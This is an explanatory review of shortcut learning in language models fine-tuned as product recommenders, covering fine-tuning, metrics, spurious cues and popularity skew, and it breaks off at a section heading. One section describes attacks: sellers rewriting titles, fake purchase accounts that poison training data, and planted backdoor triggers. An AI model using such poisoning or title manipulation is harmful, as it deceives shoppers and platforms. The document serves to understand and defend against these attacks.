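# Shortcut learning in language models fine-tuned for recommendation, and their vulnerability to adversarial inputs

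## How does a language model become a recommender, and what counts as a shortcut?

A recommender system picks the few items a particular user is most likely to want from a catalogue of products, films or songs. Conventional systems identify users and items by number. They learn a vector for each from past behaviour, compute a matching score for every pair and show the user the k items with the highest scores. *A Survey on Generative Recommendation* (Hou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) calls this task top-k recommendation. Researchers have recently also built recommenders from large language models, the kind of neural network behind ChatGPT. These recommenders take a user's past items as text and generate, score or rank items to recommend. Language models are attractive for this because pre-training on vast amounts of text has already given them information about directors, brands and genres, which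 an item number does not carry.

Pre-training alone has not been enough to make a language model a good recommender. In *TALLRec*, Bao, Wang and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT whether a given user would like a given film or book, and it either refused to answer or predicted "like" every time. The untuned models did about as well as random guessing on the questions they answered. Developers therefore train a pre-trained model, called the backbone, on prompts paired with correct answers drawn from users' real choices, a step called supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

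The fine-tuning data are usually small and uniform, so a model can score well by learning surface patterns that have little to do with what each user prefers. Someone who knows those patterns may be able to exploit them, for instance by rewording a product title. The evidence is mixed on whether this reliance on shortcuts is what makes the models easy to manipulate.

### From a purchase history to a ranked list

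*MSL* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Amazon's toy category. A user's interaction history is the ordered list of items that the user has bought, watched or rated. In this example, it includes "LeapFrog Discovery Ball", "Plush Elmo Knows Your Name" and "Blokus Game". The prompt starts with a task description, a request for a new toy that the user will like, and then lists the past titles. A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the tokens in those titles are the history tokens. The correct answer, or target, is the next toy in the user's record, "MindWare Q-Ba-Maze Cool Colors".

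The model writes its answer one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and whatever part of the title it has already produced. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding Matters*, write the probability of a whole title y, given a prompt x, as the product of these steps:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₘ | x, y₁ … yₘ₋₁)

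If a hypothetical title has three tokens with probabilities 0.02, 0.5 and 0.9, the probability of the whole title is their product, 0.009. Most of the uncertainty is in the first token, which is typical because once a title has begun, often only one continuation matches a title in the catalogue.

The model described so far can still make up a toy that doesn't exist. Developers usually prevent this with constrained decoding. They store all real titles in a prefix tree, which lists the tokens that can follow each possible beginning, and the model may choose only among those tokens at each step. The backbone in *MSL* has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, of which about 54 are valid at an average step on the toy data. To produce a list instead of a single title, the system uses beam search. It keeps the ten most probable partial titles, extends each of them, keeps the ten most probable results,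 and repeats this until the titles are complete. It then recommends those ten titles in order of probability.

*A Bi-Step Grounding Paradigm for Large Language Models in Recommendation Systems* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) ties the output to real items in another way. The model generates freely, so it may well produce the title of a film that does not exist. The method then compares the model's internal representation of that text with its representation of each real title and ranks the real titles by distance. The fine-tuning data look much the same as in the toy example, with "Traffic", "Ocean's Eleven" and "Fargo" in one history and "Crouching Tiger, Hidden Dragon" as the target.

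In the other common form, the model judges one candidate. In the sample prompt from *TALLRec*, the user liked "The Godfather" and disliked "Star Wars", the candidate is "Iron Man", and the correct output is the single word "No". The training labels come from star ratings, and on the film data anything above 3 counts as a like. *Tapping the Potential of Large Language Models as Recommender Systems* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also distinguishes models that judge given candidates from models that generate items. A developer can rank candidates by the probability of "Yes", but the model must process one prompt per candidate, which is slow for a catalogue of thousands, so in practice a faster system first draws up a shortlist.

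### What fine-tuning rewards

For the title-generating form, training lowers the following quantity, summed over the tokens of the target and averaged over the training examples:

L = − Σₜ log P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

This is the SFT loss, the negative log-probability of the correct title. For the invented title above, the three tokens contribute 3.91, 0.69 and 0.11 (in natural logarithms), for a total of 4.71. The loss falls whenever the correct token becomes more probable, whatever the reason. A token can become more probable because the history points to it, because it usually follows the previous token of the title, or because it appears in many answers to this instruction.

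In *MSL*, Wang and colleagues split the loss into two parts that sum to the whole. The first rewards the model for ranking valid tokens above tokens that would lead to a title outside the catalogue. The second rewards it for ranking the correct token above the other valid ones, and only this part trains the model to choose between items in the catalogue. On the toy and book data, they found that the first part dominated the gradient, which determines how each training step changes the weights. So much of what SFT teaches is the catalogue's naming conventions, which a decoder with a prefix tree enforces anyway.

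Because changing billions of weights takes a lot of computing resources, many developers use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Hu, Shen and colleagues introduced in *LoRA* (2021). It freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and trains two thin matrices, B and A, so that the model uses W₀ + BA in place of W₀. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, LoRA cut the number of trainable parameters by a factor of up to 10,000.

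LoRA allowed Bao and colleagues to fine-tune *TALLRec*'s seven-billion-parameter model on a single consumer graphics card. Xu and colleagues found that training all the weights gives better recommendations than using LoRA but takes longer.

### How researchers score the result

Suppose the beam search returns ten toys and the correct one, the Q-Ba-Maze, ranks third. Hit@k is 1 if the correct item is among the first k and zero otherwise, so here Hit@5 = 1. NDCG@k (normalised discounted cumulative gain) also takes the item's position into account. With one correct item, it equals 1/log₂(rank + 1) if the item is within the first k and zero otherwise, so rank 1 gives 1 and rank 3 gives 1/log₂(4) = 0.5. At rank 6, both Hit@5 and NDCG@5 would be zero. Researchers report the average of each metric over all test cases.

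These averages are low even for a model that does far better than chance. *Does LLM Focus on the Right Words?* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), presented at the ACM Web Conference in 2026, reports a Hit@5 of 0.0202 and an NDCG@5 of 0.0118 for plain SFT on the toy data. The correct toy was in the top five in about 2% of cases, compared with about 0.04% for five random picks from that catalogue. But the best conventional recommender in the comparison, which sees only item numbers, reached a Hit@5 of 0.0200. At k = 10 the language model was more clearly ahead, with 0.0330 against 0.0271.

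Small baselines also make percentage improvements look large. Raising Hit@5 from 0.020 to 0.022 is a 10% improvement, but it means only two more hits per thousand test cases.

The Yes/No form produces no list, so it needs a different metric. *TALLRec* uses AUC, the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen liked item above a randomly chosen disliked one; guessing gives 0.5. After fine-tuning on 64 film examples, the model reached 0.675, while no conventional recommender trained on the same 64 exceeded 0.52. AUC and Hit@5 scores are not comparable, and a model that distinguishes liked from disliked films well may still be poor at finding the right one among ten thousand.

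### How narrow the training data are

Wang and colleagues used three Amazon categories in their study of context bias, and *MSL* uses the same three plus office products. The sizes below exclude users and items with fewer than five interactions. The last column is calculated by simple division.

| Dataset | Users | Items | Interactions | Interactions per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toys | 19,124 | 11,758 | 165,247 | 14 |
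| Clothing | 39,230 | 22,948 | 277,534 | 12 |
| Books | 16,559 | 6,344 | 151,928 | 24 |
| Office | 4,895 | 2,414 | 53,149 | 22 |

The toy set covers 0.07 per cent of all possible user-item pairs. An average user has fewer than nine recorded interactions, and an average toy appears 14 times, which is little evidence of who likes it. The researchers cut longer histories into windows of 11, so the model predicts each toy from at most ten earlier ones. Every example in the main experiments uses the same prompt template, so the task description is identical throughout the training data, while the histories differ between users. An appendix repeats parts of the work with two other templates. Other studies train on much less data. *TALLRec* used between 1 and 256 examples, and the 2023 grounding study used 1,024 in its main comparison.

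The test data are equally narrow. Wang and colleagues sort the windows by date and use the first 80% for training, the next 10% for validation and the last 10% for testing. This is a sensible way to avoid predicting the past from the future. But the test prompts still cover the same shop category in the same wording, so any regularity in the template or in toy titles that helped in training will also help in the test.

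### Shortcuts and spurious cues

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that performs well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding test conditions. In its toy example, a network was trained to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars in the training pictures were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network easily classified new pictures with the same layout, but it did no better than random guessing once shape and corner were no longer linked, because it had learned to classify by corner.

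This separates a shortcut from ordinary overfitting. A routine test on fresh data of the same kind exposes an overfitted model, but a model that relies on a shortcut passes it. Distinguishing the shortcut from the intended solution, which in this case is to go by shape, requires data that differ systematically from the training set.

A spurious cue is an input feature that predicts the answer in the training data but is not part of the intended task. Geirhos and colleagues discuss image classifiers that recognise cows on pasture but miss them on a beach. Grass is the cue, and the shortcut is the rule that grass means cow. A model may not use every cue in its training data, so counting the cues in a dataset does not show what the model has learned from them.

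A recommender's intended task is to infer from a user's history what that user will want next. Suppose a model fine-tuned to recommend toys favours a few brands because their names begin many titles in the training set. Some of its recommendations will be correct, but it will recommend nearly the same toys when given another user's history, which a model that had learned the intended task would not do. Wang and colleagues looked for this kind of failure in what they call context bias, an over-reliance on context tokens (the task description and the part of the title already generated) at the expense of the history tokens.

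Shortcuts are harder to distinguish from intended solutions in recommendation than in the example of stars and moons. A toy that thousands of people have bought is a better guess for the next customer than an obscure one, even outside the training data. Someone who owns one Q-Ba-Maze set may well want another, so a model that repeats words from the history may be tracking a real preference. Geirhos and colleagues concede that what counts as the intended solution depends on the observer. A claim that a recommender has learned a shortcut therefore needs a test in which following the cue gives the wrong answer, not just evidence that the model gives the cue great weight.

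### Adversarial inputs and poisoned data

An adversarial input is one that someone has altered, usually slightly, to change the model's output. In recommendation, the most obvious attacker is a seller who wants more exposure for an item, meaning that it appears in the top-k lists of a larger share of users. The seller controls the item's title. In the Yes/No form, that title is part of the prompt whenever the item is the candidate. In the title-generating form, changing the title changes the string whose probability the model computes, as well as the prompt of every user who already owns the item.

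Shortcuts and adversarial inputs can occur without each other. The classifier fails on the cow on the beach even though nobody is trying to fool it. Conversely, suppose a model has correctly inferred that a user likes LeapFrog toys, and a seller falsely puts "LeapFrog" in the title of another product. The model recommends that product because it is doing its intended job with false information. A successful attack therefore does not by itself prove that the model uses a shortcut.

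Attacks also differ in when they happen. In an attack at use time, the attacker changes a title, a description or a history that the finished model reads. The model's weights stay the same, so restoring the text undoes the effect. In an earlier attack, on the training data, the attacker creates fake accounts with chosen purchases or plants chosen wording in item texts, and the developer unknowingly fine-tunes on the mixture. This changes the weights, so cleaning up the shop's pages afterwards does not remove the effect. Backdoors, which are responses to a trigger planted in this way, are attacks of this second kind. Sparse data may make such an attack easy. Fourteen invented purchases would double the record of an average toy in the Amazon set while adding less than 0.01 per cent to the data as a whole.

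## Why does fine-tuning on narrow data favour surface patterns?

The SFT loss falls whenever the correct token becomes more probable, so each training step strengthens whatever helps the prediction, in proportion to how much it helps at that point. A pattern that holds in every example and requires no inference helps from the first step. A user's taste helps less, because the model must infer it from up to ten titles that differ from prompt to prompt.

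### An example with two toys

The numbers in this example are invented. Toy A is the correct answer in 80% of the training examples and toy B in the other 20%. Each user's history comes down to one signal, h, which is +1 if the history points to A and −1 if it points to B. It points to the right toy 70% of the time, whichever toy that is. The model is a logistic regression:

log-odds of A = b + w × h

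The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio of A's probability to B's, so a value of zero means each has a 50% probability. The constant b is the same for every user, and w is the weight on the history.

Training starts with b and w at zero. The error on each example is the outcome (1 for A, 0 for B) minus the predicted 0.5. The first step changes b in proportion to the average error, and w in proportion to the average of the error times h. Among users whose correct toy is A, h averages 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, and among the others it averages −0.4. The gradients, with the sign that lowers the loss, are:

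constant term: 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × (−0.5) = 0.30

history term: 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.2 × (−0.5) × (−0.4) = 0.20

The constant therefore grows one and a half times as fast as the history weight at first. It also accounts for nearly four-fifths of the possible improvement in average loss, although it ignores the user. The average loss is 0.693 at the start, 0.500 for the best model that uses only the constant, and 0.447 for the best model that uses both.

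Training for longer does not change the recommendations. The loss is lowest at

log-odds of A = 1.386 + 0.847h

where 1.386 is ln(0.8/0.2) and 0.847 is ln(0.7/0.3). If the history points to A, the model gives A a probability of 90%. If it points to B, A still gets 63%. A ranks first for every user, which is right 80% of the time on data like the training data and 50% of the time on a balanced test with equal numbers of A and B. Following the history would score 70% on both.

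The model reached the best possible solution for its training data, so a better optimiser would reach the same one. The history would change the top recommendation only if it were correct more than 80% of the time, because otherwise its term would not outweigh the constant.

The model has still learned how informative the history is, since the probability it assigns to A varies with the history between 63% and 90%. Setting b to zero after training would make it follow the history and score 70% on the balanced test. So a model can fail such a test and still contain usable information about its users.

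### What a network learns first

Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues (2024), in *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans*, found the same order of learning in larger networks. The optimal constant solution is the best answer that ignores the input, which in the toy shop means giving A 80% every time. They trained linear networks and convolutional networks, the standard type for images, to assign several labels to each input. Early in training, the outputs approached the average of all the labels, whatever the input. People showed a similar early bias when they learned a version of the task, with pictures of planets and plants, over three days.

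For the linear networks, this early phase depended on a constant term like b. Convolutional networks without one still went through it when trained on ordinary images of handwritten digits, but not when the researchers placed each kind of digit in a separate part of a larger image, so that different kinds shared no pixels. Features shared by the inputs can therefore have the same effect as the constant term. Prompts for a language-model recommender all share a task description, which makes a similar early phase likely. However, Rubruck and colleagues did not test language models, and their networks did not start from pre-trained weights.

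A pre-trained backbone already has expectations about text, and these affect which patterns change it most. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) splits the fine-tuning loss into a part for the intended task, T, and a part for a spurious pattern, S, that accompanies it in the data:

L ≈ E[−log p(T)] + E[−log p(S | T)]

E stands for the average over the training examples. The paper argues that the gradient on the second part grows with the distance between the pattern in the new data and the pre-trained model's predictions. For instance, if one brand dominates the answers in a toy dataset far more than in ordinary text, the mismatch produces large updates. The argument depends on the assumption that a correlation is spurious if it does not hold in the broad pre-training data.

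### When the easier cue wins

The logistic model relied on the constant exactly as much as its data justified, but deep networks can rely on an easy cue more than that. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguished a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, which is how easily a model can extract it from the input. They generated data with two features. The core feature indicated the right class 90% of the time. The shortcut feature was no more predictive, but they made it easier to extract by scaling up its signal. They then measured how much more a network relied on the shortcut than a statistically optimal classifier would.

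When both features were right 90% of the time, the networks favoured the easier one. Some bias towards this shortcut remained even when it was right only 85% of the time, if its signal was 64 times as strong. Deeper networks were more biased, while linear models showed almost no bias. The toy example uses logistic regression, which is a linear model, so it leaves out this effect and may understate how much a language model relies on an easy cue.

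Which cues a network will find easy to learn is hard to predict. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) lists several competing definitions of a simple feature, one of which is how well a linear classifier can extract it from the network before training. Geirhos and colleagues compare the problem to speakers shortening "airplane" to "plane". What saves a speaker effort depends on word length, the anatomy of speech and earlier experience of the language. Similarly, what is easy for a network depends on its architecture and earlier training data.

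*Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?* (2022) directly measured how easy shortcuts are to learn. The method feeds a model the training set in portions and adds up how badly it predicts each new portion after learning from the earlier ones. A low total means the data are easy to learn. On two datasets in which the answer is a stretch of text from a given passage, the answer's position was the easiest of three shortcuts to learn, except for the language model RoBERTa on one of the datasets. This may be because RoBERTa learned to match words between question and passage better than the older BERT did.

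A cue also becomes easier to learn as it becomes more predictive, according to *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026). But not every spurious cue is easy in the sense of being learned first. On a set of bird photographs described in the same paper, an image network learned one shortcut faster than the true label and another more slowly.

A series of informal experiments on Qwen3-1.7B, a small open language model, tested which of two text features the model uses when both predict the label perfectly. In one training set, every passage labelled X was Spanish code and every passage labelled Y was English prose. The model was then tested on Spanish prose and English code, where the two features predict different labels, and it chose the label that matched the language. The experimenters repeated this for 663 pairs drawn from 37 features and gave each feature a strength score,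 similar to a chess rating. The scores correctly predicted which feature the model would use in 92% of the pairs excluded from their calculation.

The strongest features included some that run through the whole text, such as its language or the replacement of letters with digits. Truthfulness, which a reader has to judge from a passage's meaning, was among the weakest. When two features were roughly equal in strength, about 40% of the fine-tuned models used neither and gave nearly every input the same label. Naming the intended feature in the prompt usually shifted the model towards it, which is mildly encouraging for recommenders because their prompts state the task. An automated research system ran most of these experiments, and they have not been peer reviewed, so the exact figures deserve caution.

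### Where the cues come from

*Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding* (Du, He and colleagues, 2022) reviews work on older language models, most with fewer than a billion parameters, and traces shortcuts to the data, the model and the fine-tuning procedure.

Much of the review's evidence on data comes from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a second sentence follows from a first. Paid workers wrote many of the second sentences, and they often made a true one by deleting words from the first. Short second sentences that shared many words with the first therefore became a cue for "follows", and "never" and "no" became cues for a contradiction. In recommendation, nobody writes the answers, so the cues have to come from the shop's records and the developer's template. The review also reports that models concentrate on frequent tokens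 and learn rare ones poorly, even though these carry much of the information. Much of the Amazon toy catalogue is rare in this sense.

The choice of pre-trained model can affect how much a fine-tuned model relies on surface patterns. RoBERTa and BERT have similar architectures but different pre-training tasks. On a test of sentence pairs designed to make word overlap misleading, RoBERTa-base was about 20% more accurate than BERT-base. Two recommenders fine-tuned on the same purchase records may therefore learn different shortcuts if they start from different pre-trained models.

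During training, reading-comprehension models picked up a shortcut in the first few iterations, and this affected what they learned afterwards. Du and colleagues also cite evidence that training for more epochs (passes through the data) improved performance on data distributed differently from the training data. The toy example suggests that this remedy has a limit, because longer training raises the weight on the history but improves the ranking only where the history is informative enough to outweigh the cue.

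LoRA restricts how training can change the weights, but this may not reduce shortcut learning. In *Shortcuts in the Tail*, Sun and Troitskii (2026) fine-tuned a model with half a billion parameters on online comments in which mentions of certain social groups coincide with the label "toxic". They used LoRA at ranks from 16 to 256, where a lower rank means a tighter restriction. At every rank, the accuracy gap between examples that fit the spurious pattern and examples that break it stayed close to the gap after full fine-tuning.

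### How much damage a cue does

Fine-tuning can also replace a skill the model already has with a shortcut. Sun and Troitskii added a marker to the start of every negative film review and no positive ones. Before fine-tuning, a small Qwen model classified reviews with about 0.87 accuracy on a test that balanced the groups. After fine-tuning on the marked reviews, it scored about 0.51, close to guessing. The text still expressed the sentiment, but the marker predicted every label, so the model could reduce the loss without using the rest of the review.

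Few cues in real data predict the label perfectly. In *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, Singh (2026) fine-tuned two models with about a billion parameters each, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B, to judge whether sentences from film reviews were positive or negative. Singh varied the share of training examples in which letter case was a cue to the label, with negative sentences in capitals and positive ones in lower case. The robustness gap is accuracy on test sentences with the cue minus accuracy on those without it.

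| Share of examples with the cue | Examples without it, out of 2,000 | Gap, Llama (points) | Gap, Gemma (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 200 | 14.4 | 17.4 |
| 95% | 100 | 17.8 | 19.0 |
| 99% | 20 | about 51 | about 39 |

The gap is already substantial at 90%, but it widens sharply between 95% and 99%. Llama's accuracy on sentences without the cue fell from 93.2% when no training examples contained the cue to 49.0%, no better than chance, at the highest level.

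Singh ran the 99% condition again with 10,000 training examples, leaving 100 counterexamples without the cue. Llama's gap was 30.2 points, between the gaps with 20 and 100 counterexamples out of 2,000, so both the number and the share of counterexamples seem to matter. Gemma's gap barely changed, at 37.4 points, which suggests that the share matters more. The informal Qwen experiments suggested instead that only the number matters. The larger runs also involved more training steps, so this comparison cannot settle the question.

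Two other cues did less damage. One was a speaker label before each sentence, "Speaker 1" for positive and "Speaker 2" for negative. At 99%, the gap was about 30 points for Llama and 15 for Gemma. The other was word overlap in natural language inference, which was already present in the data, and Singh varied only how often it matched the correct answer. At 99%, Llama scored 95.8% on examples that fitted the cue and 81.1% on a balanced set.

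Singh also looked inside the models for a warning sign. At each layer, the study trained two probes, which are simple linear classifiers that read a property off the model's internal activations. One predicted the correct label and the other predicted whether the cue was present. Each probe has a vector of weights, and the study defined entanglement as

|cos(w_task, w_cue)|

This measure is 0 if the two vectors are perpendicular and 1 if they lie along the same line. In the runs with 10,000 examples, it reached 0.28 for Llama and 0.23 for Gemma when the cue was capital letters, but stayed below 0.01 for both when the cue was the speaker label. Yet the cue probe could detect the speaker label almost perfectly. So finding a cue in a model's activations does not show that the model bases its answers on it.

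Entanglement is less convincing as a general measure of harm. In the runs that tracked it during training, Llama's entanglement values for the speaker label and for word overlap were both between roughly 0.09 and 0.15, although the speaker label produced about twice the gap. The evidence also comes from a single-author student workshop paper on two small models. Singh went on to use entanglement as a training penalty.

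The surface cues in these experiments are probably stronger than those a recommender would encounter, since no brand is likely to account for 90% of the answers in a catalogue of 12,000 toys. But the signal competing with the cue is also much weaker in recommendation. A language model can easily judge a film review, whereas even a fine-tuned recommender rarely picks the right toy. In the two-toy shop, the outcome depended on how informative the cue was relative to the history, so a model can still rely on a weak cue when the history is also weak.

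### Whether the training method changes the result

*Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) compared SFT with two methods that, unlike SFT, also train on wrong answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of answers and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse one. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) needs only single answers labelled good or bad. The researchers applied each method to Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, on nine datasets that had a spurious pattern in either 10% or 90% of the examples. They tested the resulting 162 models on a wider range of data than the models had seen in training.

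The table gives accuracy at 10% and then at 90%, averaged over the three model sizes.

| Task and spurious pattern | SFT | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, all answers from 1 to 5 | 0.538 → 0.643 | 0.787 → 0.779 | 0.800 → 0.751 |
| Arithmetic, solutions contain certain words | 0.551 → 0.567 | 0.775 → 0.781 | 0.802 → 0.807 |
| Questions on a text, answers contain certain words | 0.466 → 0.469 | 0.305 → 0.307 | 0.311 → 0.306 |
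| Questions on a text, answers contain a date | 0.399 → 0.423 | 0.311 → 0.302 | 0.304 → 0.317 |
| Questions on a text, answer always "no answer" | 0.465 → 0.108 | 0.309 → 0.284 | 0.307 → 0.200 |
| Questions on a text, answer never in the first 30% | 0.439 → 0.320 | 0.305 → 0.301 | 0.302 → 0.290 |
| Writing with a three-word vocabulary | 0.385 → 0.329 | 0.401 → 0.371 | 0.384 → 0.399 |

On the two remaining tasks SFT scored zero at both levels, so they show nothing about the effect of the pattern on it.

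Making the spurious pattern more common lowered SFT's accuracy in three of the seven tasks shown and raised it in four. The largest fall came when 90% of the training answers were "no answer". This case is the closest match to toy A, because the model can cut most of its loss by giving the same answer every time. An irrelevant date or keyword can appear alongside a correct answer, so a model may have learned to insert it without losing accuracy.

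The rise in the first row may have occurred because the training examples taught useful arithmetic as well as a narrow range of answers. In the published example, the researchers added a division to the end of an ordinary word problem to bring the answer into the range from 1 to 5, and the worked solution still contained all the original steps.

"No answer" harmed SFT most and DPO only a little, but the methods were also trained with different settings. SFT went through the data three times at a learning rate of 0.00002, while DPO went through it once at 0.000003 and KTO once at 0.000005. DPO may have been harmed less partly because it changed the model less. The study also had no condition without the spurious pattern, so we can't tell how much harm the 10% level had already done.

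### Do larger models escape?

Du and colleagues report that larger versions of BERT and RoBERTa lost less accuracy on unfamiliar data than smaller ones. *Navigating the Shortcut Maze* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this trend continues with bigger models. The researchers fine-tuned BERT, Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and Llama 3 with 8 billion on reviews and comments with planted cues. In one dataset, the word "honestly" appeared more often the higher a reviewer's star rating was. In others, the cue was formal or casual wording, or the style of Shakespeare or Hemingway. Each dataset also had a test set that reversed the cue, so that "honestly" went with low ratings. The researchers measured how far macro F1, an accuracy score from 0 to 1 that gives every class equal weight, fell from the ordinary test to the reversed one.

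Averaged over the study's twelve combinations of dataset and cue, the drop was 0.33 for BERT, 0.11 for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, 0.16 for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and 0.15 for Llama 3. The Llama models were clearly less affected than BERT, but the larger Llama 2 model did worse than the smaller one in at least eight of the twelve tests. Most of the difference between their averages comes from the word "honestly" in restaurant reviews, where the larger model fell from 0.723 to 0.161 and the smaller one only from 0.514 to 0.472. The smaller model's apparent robustness there may be partly due to its having learned less to begin with. When the cue was writing style in a dataset of emotions, all three Llama models lost more than 0.3. Zhou and colleagues suggest that more capable models may be better at picking up subtle cues, which would make them more vulnerable to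 some shortcuts.

Shuieh and colleagues also found mixed results across model sizes. After SFT on data in which 90% of the answers were "no answer", the 70-billion-parameter model scored 0.070, lower than the 8-billion (0.133) and 3-billion (0.122) models. With KTO, the 70-billion model was the most robust of the three. The researchers say larger models may be more robust overall, but call the evidence inconclusive.

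None of these experiments includes the largest current models, but they cover the backbone size used in *TALLRec*. Size alone cannot remove a shortcut that is optimal for the training data. In the two-toy shop, any model that estimates the probabilities correctly from the same signal will recommend A to everyone. A larger backbone could change this only by extracting enough extra information from each history to be right more than 80% of the time instead of 70%.

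## Does fine-tuning make the model overlook the user's history?

In the two-toy shop, the trained model recommended toy A to everyone, although it had learned something from each user's history. Wang and colleagues looked for a similar failure, context bias, in real recommenders fine-tuned on Amazon purchases, and concluded that fine-tuning causes it. They measured how strongly each part of the prompt affects the output and examined which items the model recommended.

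### How much each part of the prompt matters

Their first tool was feature ablation attribution, which measures the importance of part of the input by removing it. The researcher runs the model on the full prompt and records the probability it assigns to a token of the answer, then masks one part of the prompt, runs the model again and records how much that probability changes. A larger change means a larger attribution. In an invented example, a token has a probability of 0.020 given the full prompt, 0.012 without the task description and 0.018 without the history. The changes are 0.008 and 0.002, so the task description has four times the attribution of the history.

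The main experiments used Llama 3.2 with three billion parameters. Before fine-tuning, the ratio between the task description and the history was about 1:1. After five epochs of SFT, it was 4.69:1 on the toy data and 6.58:1 on the clothing data. The ratio between the first token of the generated title and the history rose similarly. Wang and colleagues repeated the measurement with two other prompt templates and two other backbones, Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (1.5 billion). Fine-tuning raised the ratio every time, so the effect is not specific to one prompt wording or one model.

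The ratio is hard to interpret because it can rise even while the history gains influence. If the attribution of the task description grows from 1 to 9.4 and that of the history from 1 to 2, the ratio goes from 1:1 to 4.7:1, although the history matters twice as much as before. This happened in the two-toy shop, where training raised both the history weight and the constant. Showing that fine-tuning suppresses the history would require the two separate attributions, not just their ratio.

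The ratio also depends on how one combines the tokens' attribution values, which Wang and colleagues do not specify. Suppose the task description has 20 tokens and the history has 80. If the average description token has 4.69 times the attribution of the average history token, the whole description has only 1.17 times the attribution of the whole history. This difference in length would not explain why the ratio rises, because the prompts are equally long before and after fine-tuning, but it makes it doubtful that the description is "4.69 times as important" as the history.

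Another problem with masking the task description is that it produces a prompt unlike any in the fine-tuning data, where every example contains the description. A model that has learned to produce toy titles in response to this template may stop doing so without it. The output would then change a lot, for a reason that has little to do with how the model chooses between toys. A cleaner test would keep the template and swap in another user's history, so that every prompt still resembles the training examples.

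### What the start of a title legitimately predicts

The ratio for title beginnings can be explained without assuming that the model overlooks the user's history. Once the model has written "MindWare Q-Ba-", the rest of the product's name is almost fully determined, whoever the customer is, so even a perfect recommender would rely almost entirely on the start of the title at that step.

The user's history should matter where a title could continue in several ways. This happens above all at the first token, when the model has not yet written anything to rely on, but also after a common beginning such as "LeapFrog", which many products may share. A model that always continues "LeapFrog" with the most frequent product name, whatever the user owns, is using a shortcut. A single ratio for the whole title combines these steps with steps where ignoring the history does no harm.

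Wang and colleagues partly separate the two. They masked the history and scored each token of the correct titles by how well the model could still predict it. They then sorted the tokens into a group that the context predicts well and a group that it predicts badly. The fine-tuned model had a higher loss on the second group even when it could see the history. But an ideal recommender would show this gap too, because the second group contains the tokens at which the next purchase is really uncertain. It would be more informative to know how much the history helps with those tokens:

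gain from history = log P(yₜ | task, history, start of title) − log P(yₜ | task, start of title)

If the average gain on the hard-to-predict tokens fell towards zero during fine-tuning, the model would be losing its ability to use the history. If the gain rose, the growing attribution ratio would be much less worrying.

### Which items the model recommends

The second measurement looks at the recommendations themselves. Wang and colleagues replaced the history in the prompt with "N/A" and gave each item y a relevance score:

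r(y) = (1/|y|) × Σₜ log P(yₜ | task, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here |y| is the number of tokens in the title. The score is high if the model assigns the title a high probability without any information about the user. The researchers ranked all items by this score and divided them into five groups of equal size. After fine-tuning, nearly 80% of the model's top recommendations came from the highest-scoring fifth (the paper's introduction gives the figure as over 80%). That fifth held only about 20% of the correct answers in the test set. Its share of the recommendations grew as fine-tuning went on.

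This is better evidence of a shortcut than the attribution ratio. Toy A received all the recommendations in the two-toy shop, but it also accounted for 80% of purchases. The highest-scoring fifth of the Amazon items accounts for about a fifth of purchases. Customers as a whole do not prefer those items, so a high relevance score is a poor reason to recommend one.

A model that uses its information well could still produce some of the skew. Counting only the top recommendation exaggerates small advantages, because an item that is slightly ahead for most users ranks first for all of those users. A few bestsellers within the group could also receive many recommendations while the rest of the group sells poorly.

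The score is an average per token, so it favours long titles with predictable endings. The earlier example of a title with token probabilities of 0.02, 0.5 and 0.9 has a score of −4.71/3 = −1.57. If the title had three more tokens, each with a probability of 0.99, its score would rise to −0.79, even though the title as a whole would be slightly less probable. Many titles may therefore be in the highest-scoring group because of their length and predictable endings, rather than their relation to the task description.

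The results for different models make the answer even less clear. To measure skew, the study subtracts each group's share of the users' histories from its share of the top five recommendations. DGU@5 is the gap between the largest and smallest of these five differences, so zero means that the recommendations match the histories. The last row of the table gives results with the recommendation-specific loss from *MSL* instead of plain SFT.

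| Model | NDCG@5, toys | DGU@5, toys | NDCG@5, clothing | DGU@5, clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.0098 | 0.485 | 0.0018 | 0.354 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 0.0118 | 0.612 | 0.0038 | 0.491 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 0.0151 | 0.686 | 0.0039 | 0.580 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion, *MSL* loss | 0.0198 | 0.716 | 0.0077 | 0.582 |

The more accurate models are also more skewed, which is the opposite of what one would expect if the skew simply measured a failure to personalise. Higher accuracy does not require more skew, however, since GDRT, the study's own training method, lowered the skew and raised NDCG@5 in all eight of these cases. The study gives no DGU for conventional recommenders, so it is hard to say how much skew a good recommender would normally have.

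Wang and colleagues warn that the skew would reward sellers for clickbait-like titles that fit the context well. This directly links a shortcut to a way of manipulating the model, but they did not test it by rewriting any titles.

### Does co-occurrence explain it?

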